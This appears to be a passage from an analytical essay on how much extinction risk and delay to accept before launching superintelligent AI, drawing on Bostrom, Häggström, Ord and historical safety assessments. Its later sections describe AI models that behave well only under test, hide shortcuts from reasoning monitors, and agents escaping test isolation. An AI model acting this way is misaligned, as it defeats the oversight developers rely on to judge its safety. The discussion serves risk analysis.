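Safety research may progress faster once the system is built. Researchers can then test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use its abilities in their work, whereas before they can study only theories and weaker systems. Bostrom therefore separates the time until the system exists from any pause between its completion and its launch.

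In one scenario, the system already exists and its risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the following year, 5 percent for the next five years and 2 percent after that. The first two stages together cut the risk almost in half. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent. Each of these pauses ends exactly when a slower stage begins. Bostrom made up this schedule for illustration, so the results are a poor guide to how many months of testing a real system would need.

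Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach the capability quickly, then pause before using it widely. This can call for a large speed-up. In another scenario, the system is 20 years away, today's risk is 20 percent and safety progress in the meantime is 5 percent a year. If the planner could have the system today, the best plan would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch almost 19 years ahead of schedule. The risk at launch would be about 10 percent, compared with 5 percent on the original schedule. The planner accepts the extra risk because so many people would otherwise die during the wait.

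This plan assumes that two decades of preparation would not make the final tests more informative, and that the planner can contain the finished system while researchers study it. If the system could escape or deceive its testers, building it would already carry part of the transition risk, and the later pause could not prevent that part.

The best length for the pause also depends on the mortality rate at the time. If medical advances cut annual mortality to one in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause in the first scenario, which starts from a risk of 80 percent, would be 18 years instead of 6.3. If new weapons or a major war doubled mortality, it would be 2.6 years. A planner could therefore look for treatments for ageing that do not require launching the full system. If they worked, far fewer people would die in each year of delay.

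### The value of keeping the option to wait

So far we have assumed that the planner knows the risk. If the risk is uncertain, waiting has a further advantage, because the planner can usually reverse a delay but cannot reverse extinction. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 50 percent risk of extinction. Flourishing is again worth 100 and life without the technology 60. Launching today has an expected value of 75. If the planner could first find out which case is true, they would launch a safe technology and get 100, or decline a dangerous one and keep 60, for an average of 80. The answer is valuable only because it could change the decision, and waiting for it is worthwhile if the delay loses less than about 6 percent of the value.

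Bostrom adds tests to the model that includes a pause. At the start, the planner thinks the system is equally likely to have any of seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent. Safety work gradually lowers the risk, and a test takes place each time it has fallen by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. The planner's average estimate of the risk is 50 percent at first and 40 percent when the first test is due. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent.

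The planner now follows a rule for whether to launch after each possible run of results, instead of choosing a date in advance. In the scenario where the system already exists, the average wait is 1.4 years if the original risk was 1 percent and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent. Compared with the best fixed date, the rule delays the launch by about 14 months on average and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent.

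In a similar scenario with faster safety progress, testing brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the average risk, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The planner is still better off, because systems that pass can launch sooner than those that fail. In both scenarios the remaining risk is high, partly because these tests can identify terrible systems but can barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

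A planner may also be able to adopt a technology gradually. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might turn out to be harmful, while society learns about the risks over time. In their model, the best path is gradual, and adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more productive technology would do more harm if it went wrong, so society gains more by learning about the risks first.

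Whether to wait also depends on how regulators learn about harms. Gans (2024) also studies the best rate of adoption when harms are uncertain. If regulators learn mainly by seeing the technology in use, delaying adoption also delays the evidence, so faster adoption can be better, especially if they can reverse it. This is a serious argument against delaying a chatbot that gives bad advice, but a much weaker one against delaying a two-outcome technology, whose first serious harm may be extinction. Gradual adoption helps with such a technology only if weaker versions or limited uses reveal something about the danger of the full launch.

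### Why the answers differ so widely

The acceptable risk ranges from 1 to 97 percent, depending on the model. The figures for Binder and for Bostrom's later launch assume safety progress of 10 percent a year.

| Model | Alternative to going ahead | What success brings | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Jones, log utility | Switching the AI off | Faster growth | 33% |
| Jones, γ of 2 | Switching the AI off | Faster growth | 4% |
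| Jones, γ of 2 | Never using the AI | Faster growth and lives twice as long | 29% |
| Binder | Launching later | An end to other extinction risks | 1% |
| Bostrom | Never launching | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% |
| Bostrom | Launching later | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 19% |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the models use the same inputs. Using a yearly mortality of 2.5 percent in Binder's formula raises the acceptable risk from 1 percent to 20 percent, close to Bostrom's 19. Without the option of launching later, Bostrom's figure rises to 97 percent. If Jones's planner ignores consumption and discounting, the break-even risk is one minus the ratio of mortality after the launch to mortality before it, which is the same calculation as Bostrom's. Jones gets 50 percent and Bostrom 97 because Jones assumes that AI would double life expectancy and Bostrom assumes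 that it would multiply it by 35.

Jones and Bostrom also apply risk aversion to different things. For Jones, it describes how quickly extra consumption within a year loses its value to a person, and values of 2 or 3 make a large difference. Bostrom applies it to the total amount of good life a person gets. Studies of how people value longer lives suggest a figure of about 0.26, so a very long life keeps most of its appeal. But those studies covered lifespans that people can imagine from experience, so the results are weak evidence about someone who might live for 1,400 years.

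More accurate forecasts of AI would not settle the choice between 1 percent and 19 percent, because it depends mostly on whether to count ordinary deaths as a harm of waiting and how heavily to weigh them against the loss of all future generations.

### Assumptions the models share

The timing models assume that safety improves with time alone. Houlden points out that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people use it for safety work. A planner could pay for more of that work. In the talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) starts from the same value of $10 million per life. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over two decades, that is about 5 percent of national income a year.

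This first estimate assumes that the money would remove the risk entirely. In the fuller model, the best share of income to spend depends on how effective the spending is. Even if raising the safety budget by 1 percent reduced a 1 percent risk by only one ten-thousandth of its size, the planner should spend about 1.8 percent of national income. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. A planner who spent this much might not have to choose between a dangerous launch and a long delay, because the spending would raise s, the rate of safety progress.

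Waiting could also make the launch more dangerous, a possibility the timing models exclude. Bostrom warns that if computer hardware and algorithms kept improving during a pause in AI development, progress afterward might be sudden, and society would have had less practice with weaker systems. A planner with no rivals could reduce this risk by slowing hardware too, but that would delay many harmless uses of computers.

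A planner might also keep postponing the launch indefinitely. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to go in but balks at the cold water each time. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have good personal reasons to leave the launch to the next. Rivals would probably end such delays, so the danger is greatest when there is only one planner.

Finally, each model considers a single gamble, and a rule that looks reasonable for one gamble can be disastrous when repeated. In the best-known example, which Houlden mentions, a planner who maximises expected welfare should always accept a gamble with an even chance of extinction and an even chance of slightly more than doubling everything of value. After ten such gambles, the chance that anyone is still alive is below one in 1,000. Smaller risks also accumulate. A planner who accepted a 5 percent risk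 of extinction for each of 14 new technologies would leave humanity with slightly less than an even chance of surviving them all. If more such technologies may follow, the planner has to consider the risks already taken and those still to come, rather than accept up to the break-even risk each time.

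## Whose interests the decision should count

How much risk a planner should accept depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, from an impersonal view, which also counts those of everyone who might live later.

On either view extinction would be terrible, since it would kill eight billion people. On the impersonal view it would also prevent every life that might have followed, which could be a far greater loss. People who hold the person-affecting view answer that creating a happy person, unlike helping an existing one, benefits nobody, because someone who never exists misses nothing. Critics reply that if only existing people counted, nothing would be lost if everyone alive had a long and happy life and humanity then died out, yet most people do mind whether humanity continues.

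### Ten million years or six months

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concluded that safety should take priority over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay would lose only a small part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future could last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years, or 1 percent of that time. The argument assumes that the value of lives adds up across people and does not shrink much if they come later.

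Numbers this large can also justify absurd caution. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) points out that on Bostrom's highest estimates of the future population, even a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of catastrophe would mean trillions of expected deaths. The chance that crossing a street will set off a global disaster is probably higher than that. Häggström now thinks it is unnecessary and impractical to invoke distant generations when arguing for action on AI, because AI might kill everyone now alive.

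Bostrom's 2026 model counts only existing people, which makes the trade-off between delay and risk very different. About 2.5 percent of people die in each year of waiting. If the risk of extinction at launch is 20 percent, four in five of those people would have survived the launch and gained a very long life had it not been delayed. A year's delay therefore does about as much harm as two percentage points of extinction risk, so lowering the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about six months.

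The 2026 paper develops a case that Bostrom had already described in 2003. If nobody alive would live long enough to benefit from the technology, a person-affecting planner would see extinction as the loss of about 40 years from each life. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. If some people might live long enough, the planner should put more emphasis on speed. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance that some would below about 1 percent.

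Even limited concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by 5 percent of its current level each year. In the 2026 model, existing people do best if the technology is launched after about nine years, when the risk is 32 percent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16 percent.

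### Objections to the 2026 argument

One reader of Bostrom's paper imagined killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Someone who did not know which group they would be in could expect to live another 42 years, slightly more than today's 40. By the measure in Bostrom's simplest model, this is an improvement, and exactly as good as launching the technology with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom notes that the risk in the model can also stand for the share of the population expected to die.

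The reader thought almost everyone would find the killing horrible. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the launch is worse, because a failed launch would leave nobody, whereas the killing would leave 240 million people who could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the model shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, but that this does not make a 97 percent risk acceptable. His later models usually give much lower figures. He also suggested that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes are equally good by some measure. A lottery would give everyone the same chance, but it would leave a few people with enormously long lives and the rest dead, and some egalitarians object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

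The problem remains at lower levels of risk. If the best launch carries a 32 percent risk, the comparable question is whether it would be right to kill about a third of humanity. The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance may matter for a government deciding whether to ban a technology, but it does less to excuse the developer that launches it. The inequality is a real difference between the cases, and it means that life expectancy is an incomplete guide to what is right.

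Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticized. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry towards superintelligence. If challenged, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what follows from the person-affecting view. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish that analysis now and leave the impersonal one for later. Bostrom had planned to include both, but he left out the impersonal analysis to keep the paper from growing even longer and has said he may never finish it.

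Bostrom thinks the person-affecting view may be one component of a more plausible ethics, or one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly where delegates for different moral views bargain. He does not claim that the view is correct. Philosophers often work out the consequences of one view at a time, and he had already done so for the impersonal view. He adds that governments do not act as if they held the impersonal view either, since they spend far more on their current citizens than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste. But someone can care less about future people than about present ones and still care whether any future people exist.

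If the person-affecting view is only one part of the full ethics, the launch dates in the 2026 paper are too early as overall advice, unless another part favours speed. Delegates for future generations would care far more about a small reduction in risk than about a delay of a few decades, while delegates for existing people would care about the deaths during that delay. The two groups might agree to a longer wait with much more spending on medicine for the people living through it.

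Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing and largely ignores what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. A planner could reply that people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström considers this unacceptable paternalism when the result is a high risk of killing everyone. His guess about what people would accept may be wrong, particularly for those who are already dying.

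### Why the old, the ill and the poor may want an earlier launch

A single launch date cannot suit everyone. Someone with two years to live would probably die during a long wait, while a healthy 20-year-old could expect to survive it. The table applies Bostrom's timing formula to people with different life expectancies, starting from a risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Expected years left without the technology | Highest risk at which to launch | Best wait |
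|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 82% | None |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

People whose lives are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. The poor have this interest in an early launch only if they would share in its benefits. Bostrom assumes in his models that everyone who survives would live longer, and he leaves aside the possibility that the leading country or developer would gain more than others.

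Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an even earlier launch, because it adds weight to the interests of the old, the ill and the poor. How strongly it favours an earlier launch depends on what counts as being badly off.

Giving priority to the badly off favors the old if we measure how badly off people are by the years they have left, but it favors the young, who can wait longer, if we measure it by the years they have lived. Bostrom uses an example to reject the second measure. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let either one live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim merely for having lived less.

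Another measure is the total length of a person's life. In rich countries, children can expect longer total lives than today's older adults because of decades of future medical progress. Giving priority to people with the shortest lives would again favour an earlier launch in those countries. In poor countries, where more infants die, the effect is unclear.

The best case for waiting comes from the idea that a life is complete at about 70. On this view, the old would gain little from further years, while a failed launch could deprive the young of the years they would normally have. Bostrom suspects the idea seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the technology might cure. Even today, many old people value extra time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange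 for excellent health.

Concern for relatives complicates these interests. A grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren might prefer to hurry for hers. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out, but they do so only among people already alive, because people not yet born have no older relatives whom hurrying could save.

Older Americans seem no keener than younger ones on developing AI quickly. YouGov (2026) found in late spring that 18 percent of those aged 45 or over thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 28 percent of younger adults. In a poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, voters aged 65 or over were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too fast. These results are a reason to ask older people what they want before speaking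 for them, though they don't refute Bostrom's account of older people's interests. Older respondents may think the risk is high, doubt that the treatments would arrive in time, or care about their grandchildren.

### Asking everyone

Nobody could opt out of the launch of a technology that might bring either extreme flourishing or extinction, the way a patient can refuse a risky operation. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, but the leaders of AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

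AI could bring benefits far greater than five minutes saved, so the passengers' obvious answer does not settle what humanity should answer. Nor can anyone ask permission for every conceivable risk. Häggström would not object to a one-in-10<sup>30</sup> chance of catastrophe, but a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept an extinction risk from AI of up to 2 percent, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Other people would choose different limits, so someone has to decide whose limit applies.

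Informed consent in medicine gives each patient a veto. Extending that veto to everyone on Earth would stop almost any large project, including many that are useful and fairly safe. Yet the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that a procedure without a right to opt out should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore proposes democratic consent instead. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In his later criticism of Bostrom, he asks for a solid majority of the world's population to agree.

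Under this standard, a majority could still impose a risk of death on a large minority, and young children and future generations could not vote. A vote to wait also imposes a loss on people who did not agree to it, such as a dying person who would gladly take the risk for a chance of being saved. Opponents of a launch can answer that failing to rescue someone is less serious than exposing them to a new danger. Most people accept some such distinction, but it is harder to rely on if a government actively prevents the rescue.

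A vote would count as asking for people's consent only if they knew roughly how large the risk was, could choose to launch, wait or refuse, and could expect developers to obey the result. Buying a product does not meet this test, because paying for a chatbot doesn't show that a customer accepts a risk to everyone else.

### American opinion in autumn 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults by the research centre AP-NORC. Sixty-four percent, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, said AI was developing too quickly. A quarter thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow.

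Many Americans also feared for human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, although Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports another September poll, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

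These results make it hard for a developer to claim that the public has tacitly agreed to full-speed development. They are weaker evidence that the public would refuse the technology altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. People may also think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs. Someone concerned about survival might still accept a small risk of extinction for a cure for ageing, and general questions about pace or concern do not measure how small that risk would have to be.

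Many people may not have a settled view. In February, 16 percent of respondents in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) were not sure about the pace. Opinion has also changed quickly among some groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 percent. People who consented to a launch could not withdraw that consent afterward, whereas voters can repeal a tax they no longer support.

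Americans are also only about 4 percent of the people a launch would put at risk. A vote that met Häggström's standard would have to include the rest of the world, and voters would have to know how large the risk was, which nobody can yet estimate with much confidence.

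## Judging safety when the first failure may be the last

The planner in the earlier models either knows the risk of launching or has tests that help reveal it. A real developer has to estimate the risk, and even a careful one with no rivals could get it badly wrong. Engineers usually discover their mistakes when something fails. In 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket exploded because leftover code set off a cascade of failures, and in 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) collects these and many other errors. Investigators found the causes of both accidents, so engineers could avoid them on later flights.

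If a launch caused extinction, nobody would be left to investigate. The developer would have to find the mistake beforehand, by reasoning or by studying systems too weak to do such harm. Physicists faced a similar problem during the Second World War.

### The fear that the atmosphere would burn

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of theoretical physicists at Berkeley to discuss whether an atomic bomb was feasible. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb started this reaction, and the reaction heated the surrounding air enough to keep going, it might spread through the whole atmosphere.

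Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, calculated whether it could happen and found it extremely unlikely. Serber (1992) recalls in *The Los Alamos Primer* that it was "a question only for a few hours", but that Compton's mention of it ended up in a document sent to Washington, and officials kept asking about it.

Such a fire faces two main obstacles. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other electrically, so they rarely fuse unless they collide at very high speed. Very hot air also loses energy quickly, because its electrons emit radiation that escapes through the transparent air around it. The fire can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it.

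Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later compared the two rates in detail, choosing assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Even when they assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted almost every time they collided, the air lost energy faster than the reactions produced it. The margin narrowed at the highest temperatures, but only a bomb much larger than any then planned could have heated enough air to those temperatures. Even then, another kind of energy loss would have stopped the reaction.

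Their report mentioned a remote chance that the fire might spread in some more complicated way, and it called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The report is dated August 1946, 13 months after Trinity, the first atomic test. In a 1991 interview, published by Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe maintained that the answer had been "absolutely clear" before the test. On the day of the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. The length of the flash so surprised James Conant, one of the project's leaders, that he briefly thought it had.

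### The three-in-a-million threshold

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. In Buck's account, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world exceeded three in a million, and the scientists had calculated that it was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, about nine times smaller.

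Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In Nautilus, the science writer Philip Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The physicist Adrian Kent thinks Compton probably said it, because he would surely have corrected a magazine that wrongly accused him of gambling with humanity, and Kent knows of no attempt to do so (*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, 2003). Compton died three years after the article appeared, so his silence is suggestive but not conclusive.

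Kent and Bethe agree that Compton's figure for the probability of catastrophe has no basis. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave no such probability, nor any result from which to derive one. When Kent contacted Bethe in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe also said that Compton had never seen the calculations.

Later work supports Bethe on the physics. In 1975, after a magazine article revived the fear, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the analysis with modern computers. They assumed reaction rates well above the measured ones and an explosion of 375 megatons. In their calculations, the reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5 percent to the explosion's energy. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) concluded that igniting the air or the sea was "completely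 impossible".

Soon after the war, Bethe told a Senate committee only that igniting the atmosphere seemed "extremely unlikely", Time reported. He later said it was "not a matter of probabilities". Both statements can be reasonable. The laws of physics either allow the atmosphere to burn or they don't, but the people deciding whether to test the bomb in July 1945 also had to consider the chance that they had overlooked something.

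### How a calculation can understate the risk

On 1 March 1954, less than nine years after Trinity, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers, physicists from the laboratory that built the Trinity bomb, expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15. They had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as unimportant, but it contributed much of the energy. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

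Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo to show that experts can make a serious error in a well-understood field when they know the stakes are high. A calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, the reader thinks the risk of catastrophe would be one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the reader's estimate. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

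The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though a mistake can kill. A calculation can be wrong because of an arithmetic slip, because the model leaves out something important, as at Castle Bravo, or because the underlying theory is inadequate. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was only 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

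If a moderate risk estimate is flawed, the true risk could just as well be lower as higher, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to end in disaster. They also accept that their own argument might be flawed, but a reader who gave it only a 10 percent chance of being right should still raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

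Few people put the risk from advanced AI anywhere near one in a billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls the claimed probabilities "very far from tiny" and points out that they must come from experts' contested judgements. But the problem could arise later if a developer argued that its safety work had made a launch almost safe. The table uses invented numbers and assumes a 20 percent risk of extinction if the developer's argument is flawed.

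| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2.1% |
| 0% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |

A planner who would accept a risk of 1 percent might launch because the calculated risk was 0.1 percent, even if the overall risk, which includes the chance that the argument behind the calculation is flawed, was twice the limit. Reducing the calculated risk to zero would barely lower the overall risk. Checking the argument until the chance of a flaw had fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent would bring the overall risk well below the limit.

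### The collider safety reports

In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island, might create "killer strangelets". These are hypothetical clumps of matter that would convert any ordinary matter they touched into strange matter, and eventually the whole Earth. Two groups of physicists assessed the danger. Both had theoretical reasons to think such strangelets could not exist, and both used evidence from space, where cosmic rays have caused violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

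One group concluded that the chance of a rapid catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years was below one in 50 million. Kent multiplies this by the world population of six billion, for an upper limit of 120 expected deaths. He doubts that any government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The group's leader called the multiplication "absurd". But anyone who, like Kent, thinks a disaster is at least as bad as the sum of the deaths it causes has to take the result seriously.

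The same group said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million periods of ten years, each with a risk of up to one in 50 million, so even within their limit the collider could have been more likely than not to destroy the Earth in that time. The other group first wrote that a limit of about one in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the reassurance and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knows, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation based on the revised paper, and in April 2003 its website still linked to the original. Press interest had faded once the reports came out, and *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that it did not return when their errors became known.

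These figures are upper limits, and the real risk may have been zero. Kent accepts that it was zero if current theory is correct. He objects that the physicists presented the limits as sufficient reassurance on their own.

The evidence from space had another weakness, which the original assessors missed. Even if collisions of this kind did destroy planets, anyone alive to discuss the matter would be on a planet that had been lucky, and would still see an intact Earth. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. They corrected for it using evidence about when planets formed and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

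The later safety study for the Large Hadron Collider was better protected against mistakes, because each of its arguments covered a possible failure of the one before. The first was that any tiny black holes the machine made would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but still wanted more analysis. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and there was a one-in-10,000 chance that the whole case was flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no good basis for such confidence.

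Kent starts from British rules for nuclear waste, which set a target of one in a million a year for the risk to a small group of people. Scaling this up to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year for a global catastrophe, even without counting future generations. Kent concedes that the comparison leaves out the benefits of an experiment. That omission matters far more for a technology that might end disease than for a particle collider, so his limit is a poor guide to when to launch such a technology. His advice about procedure is easier to apply. He says that society should agree on an acceptable risk well in advance, and that the assessors should include experts with no stake in the project. His earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, recommends assigning someone to look for flaws in the safety case.

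### Whether the first critical attempt must succeed

The collider physicists could look at what similar collisions had done in nature. Developers of superintelligence have no such record, so most of their evidence must come from weaker systems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this evidence will not be good enough.

As long as an AI is too weak to defeat humanity, people survive its failures and can learn from them. Once an AI is strong enough, people might not survive a failure. Developers have to devise and test their safety methods on the weaker AIs, and the methods then have to work on the first attempt with a stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs. However, engineers who lose a probe can build another.

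Tests could also mislead because an AI with harmful goals might behave well while people could still switch it off, and act on those goals only when it expected to succeed. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of safety, and a rule that makes the launch depend on test results would be no more reliable than the tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe system passes a test 99 percent of the time. If a dangerous one passes only 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the system is dangerous from 50 to about 9 percent. If a dangerous system can recognise the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 48 percent.

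Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, and they call for a global ban. The argument that the first failure may be the last isn't enough to support their position, because people sometimes get a difficult thing right the first time. Their chances depend on how much they can learn beforehand.

Their critics expect developers to learn a great deal. AI companies release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and the launch of superintelligence may stand out no more than any other release. Methods that worked on one model would then need to handle only a small change in the next. Bad tendencies should also appear first in systems too weak or clumsy to hide them, and cause smaller accidents that developers can study.

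The reply is weaker if progress is fast, and Nielsen notes that even experts can fail to foresee a sudden change. Admiral William Leahy, citing his expertise in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Small steps may not be enough either. The United States had exploded a hydrogen device in 1952, but it used a different fuel, so the test did not reveal the error about lithium that mattered at Castle Bravo. Gradual development gives good warning of problems that grow with capability, but much less warning of a problem that appears only when an AI has a realistic chance of escaping control.

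### What smaller failures can teach

How much developers learn from a failure that people survive depends on how they look for the problem and what they change afterwards. Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If a developer notices that a model's reasoning mentions shortcuts that avoid doing the task properly, and penalises each mention, the model might take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them.

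A developer who looked only at the written reasoning could not tell these two results apart. A correction can thus remove the signs of a problem without fixing it, which makes the next test easier to pass. A developer who also checked the finished work might find the hidden shortcuts and stop penalising what the model writes. It is less clear whether the same developer could tell if a much more capable model were hiding something more serious.

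Developers could learn more from an AI escaping a test. For example, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test might break out of it and into another company's computers, apparently to find out how the test is scored, without hurting anyone.

Such a break-in would be a valuable warning. Investigators could examine what the agents had done, and developers would learn that agents can defeat the isolation the test relied on, without having to guess how a superintelligence would behave. But the failure would have happened during a safety evaluation, when a cautious developer expects to study a dangerous system without being exposed to it. With a far more capable system, the same kind of failure could be impossible to recover from. Any plan to build a system quickly and then pause for tests carries this risk.

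Learning from a small failure also requires both repairing its immediate cause and re-examining the estimate of risk. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the argument behind a risk estimate correctly predicts smaller and more frequent accidents. Suppose a developer's safety case implies that agents will escape their test environment once in 1,000 evaluations, and three escape in the first 100. If the safety case were right, the chance of three or more escapes would be less than one in 6,000. The developer should therefore doubt what the safety case implies about extinction, even if all three escape routes have been closed and nobody has been hurt. A developer with rivals might recognize this and still not slow down.

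A hundred evaluations without an escape would be less informative, because that result would be likely if the true rate were one in 1,000 but would also happen more than a third of the time if it were one in 100. If agents had learned to behave well whenever they recognised an evaluation, even a much longer clean record would be little evidence of what they would do after the launch.

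## Why a developer's own incentives fall short

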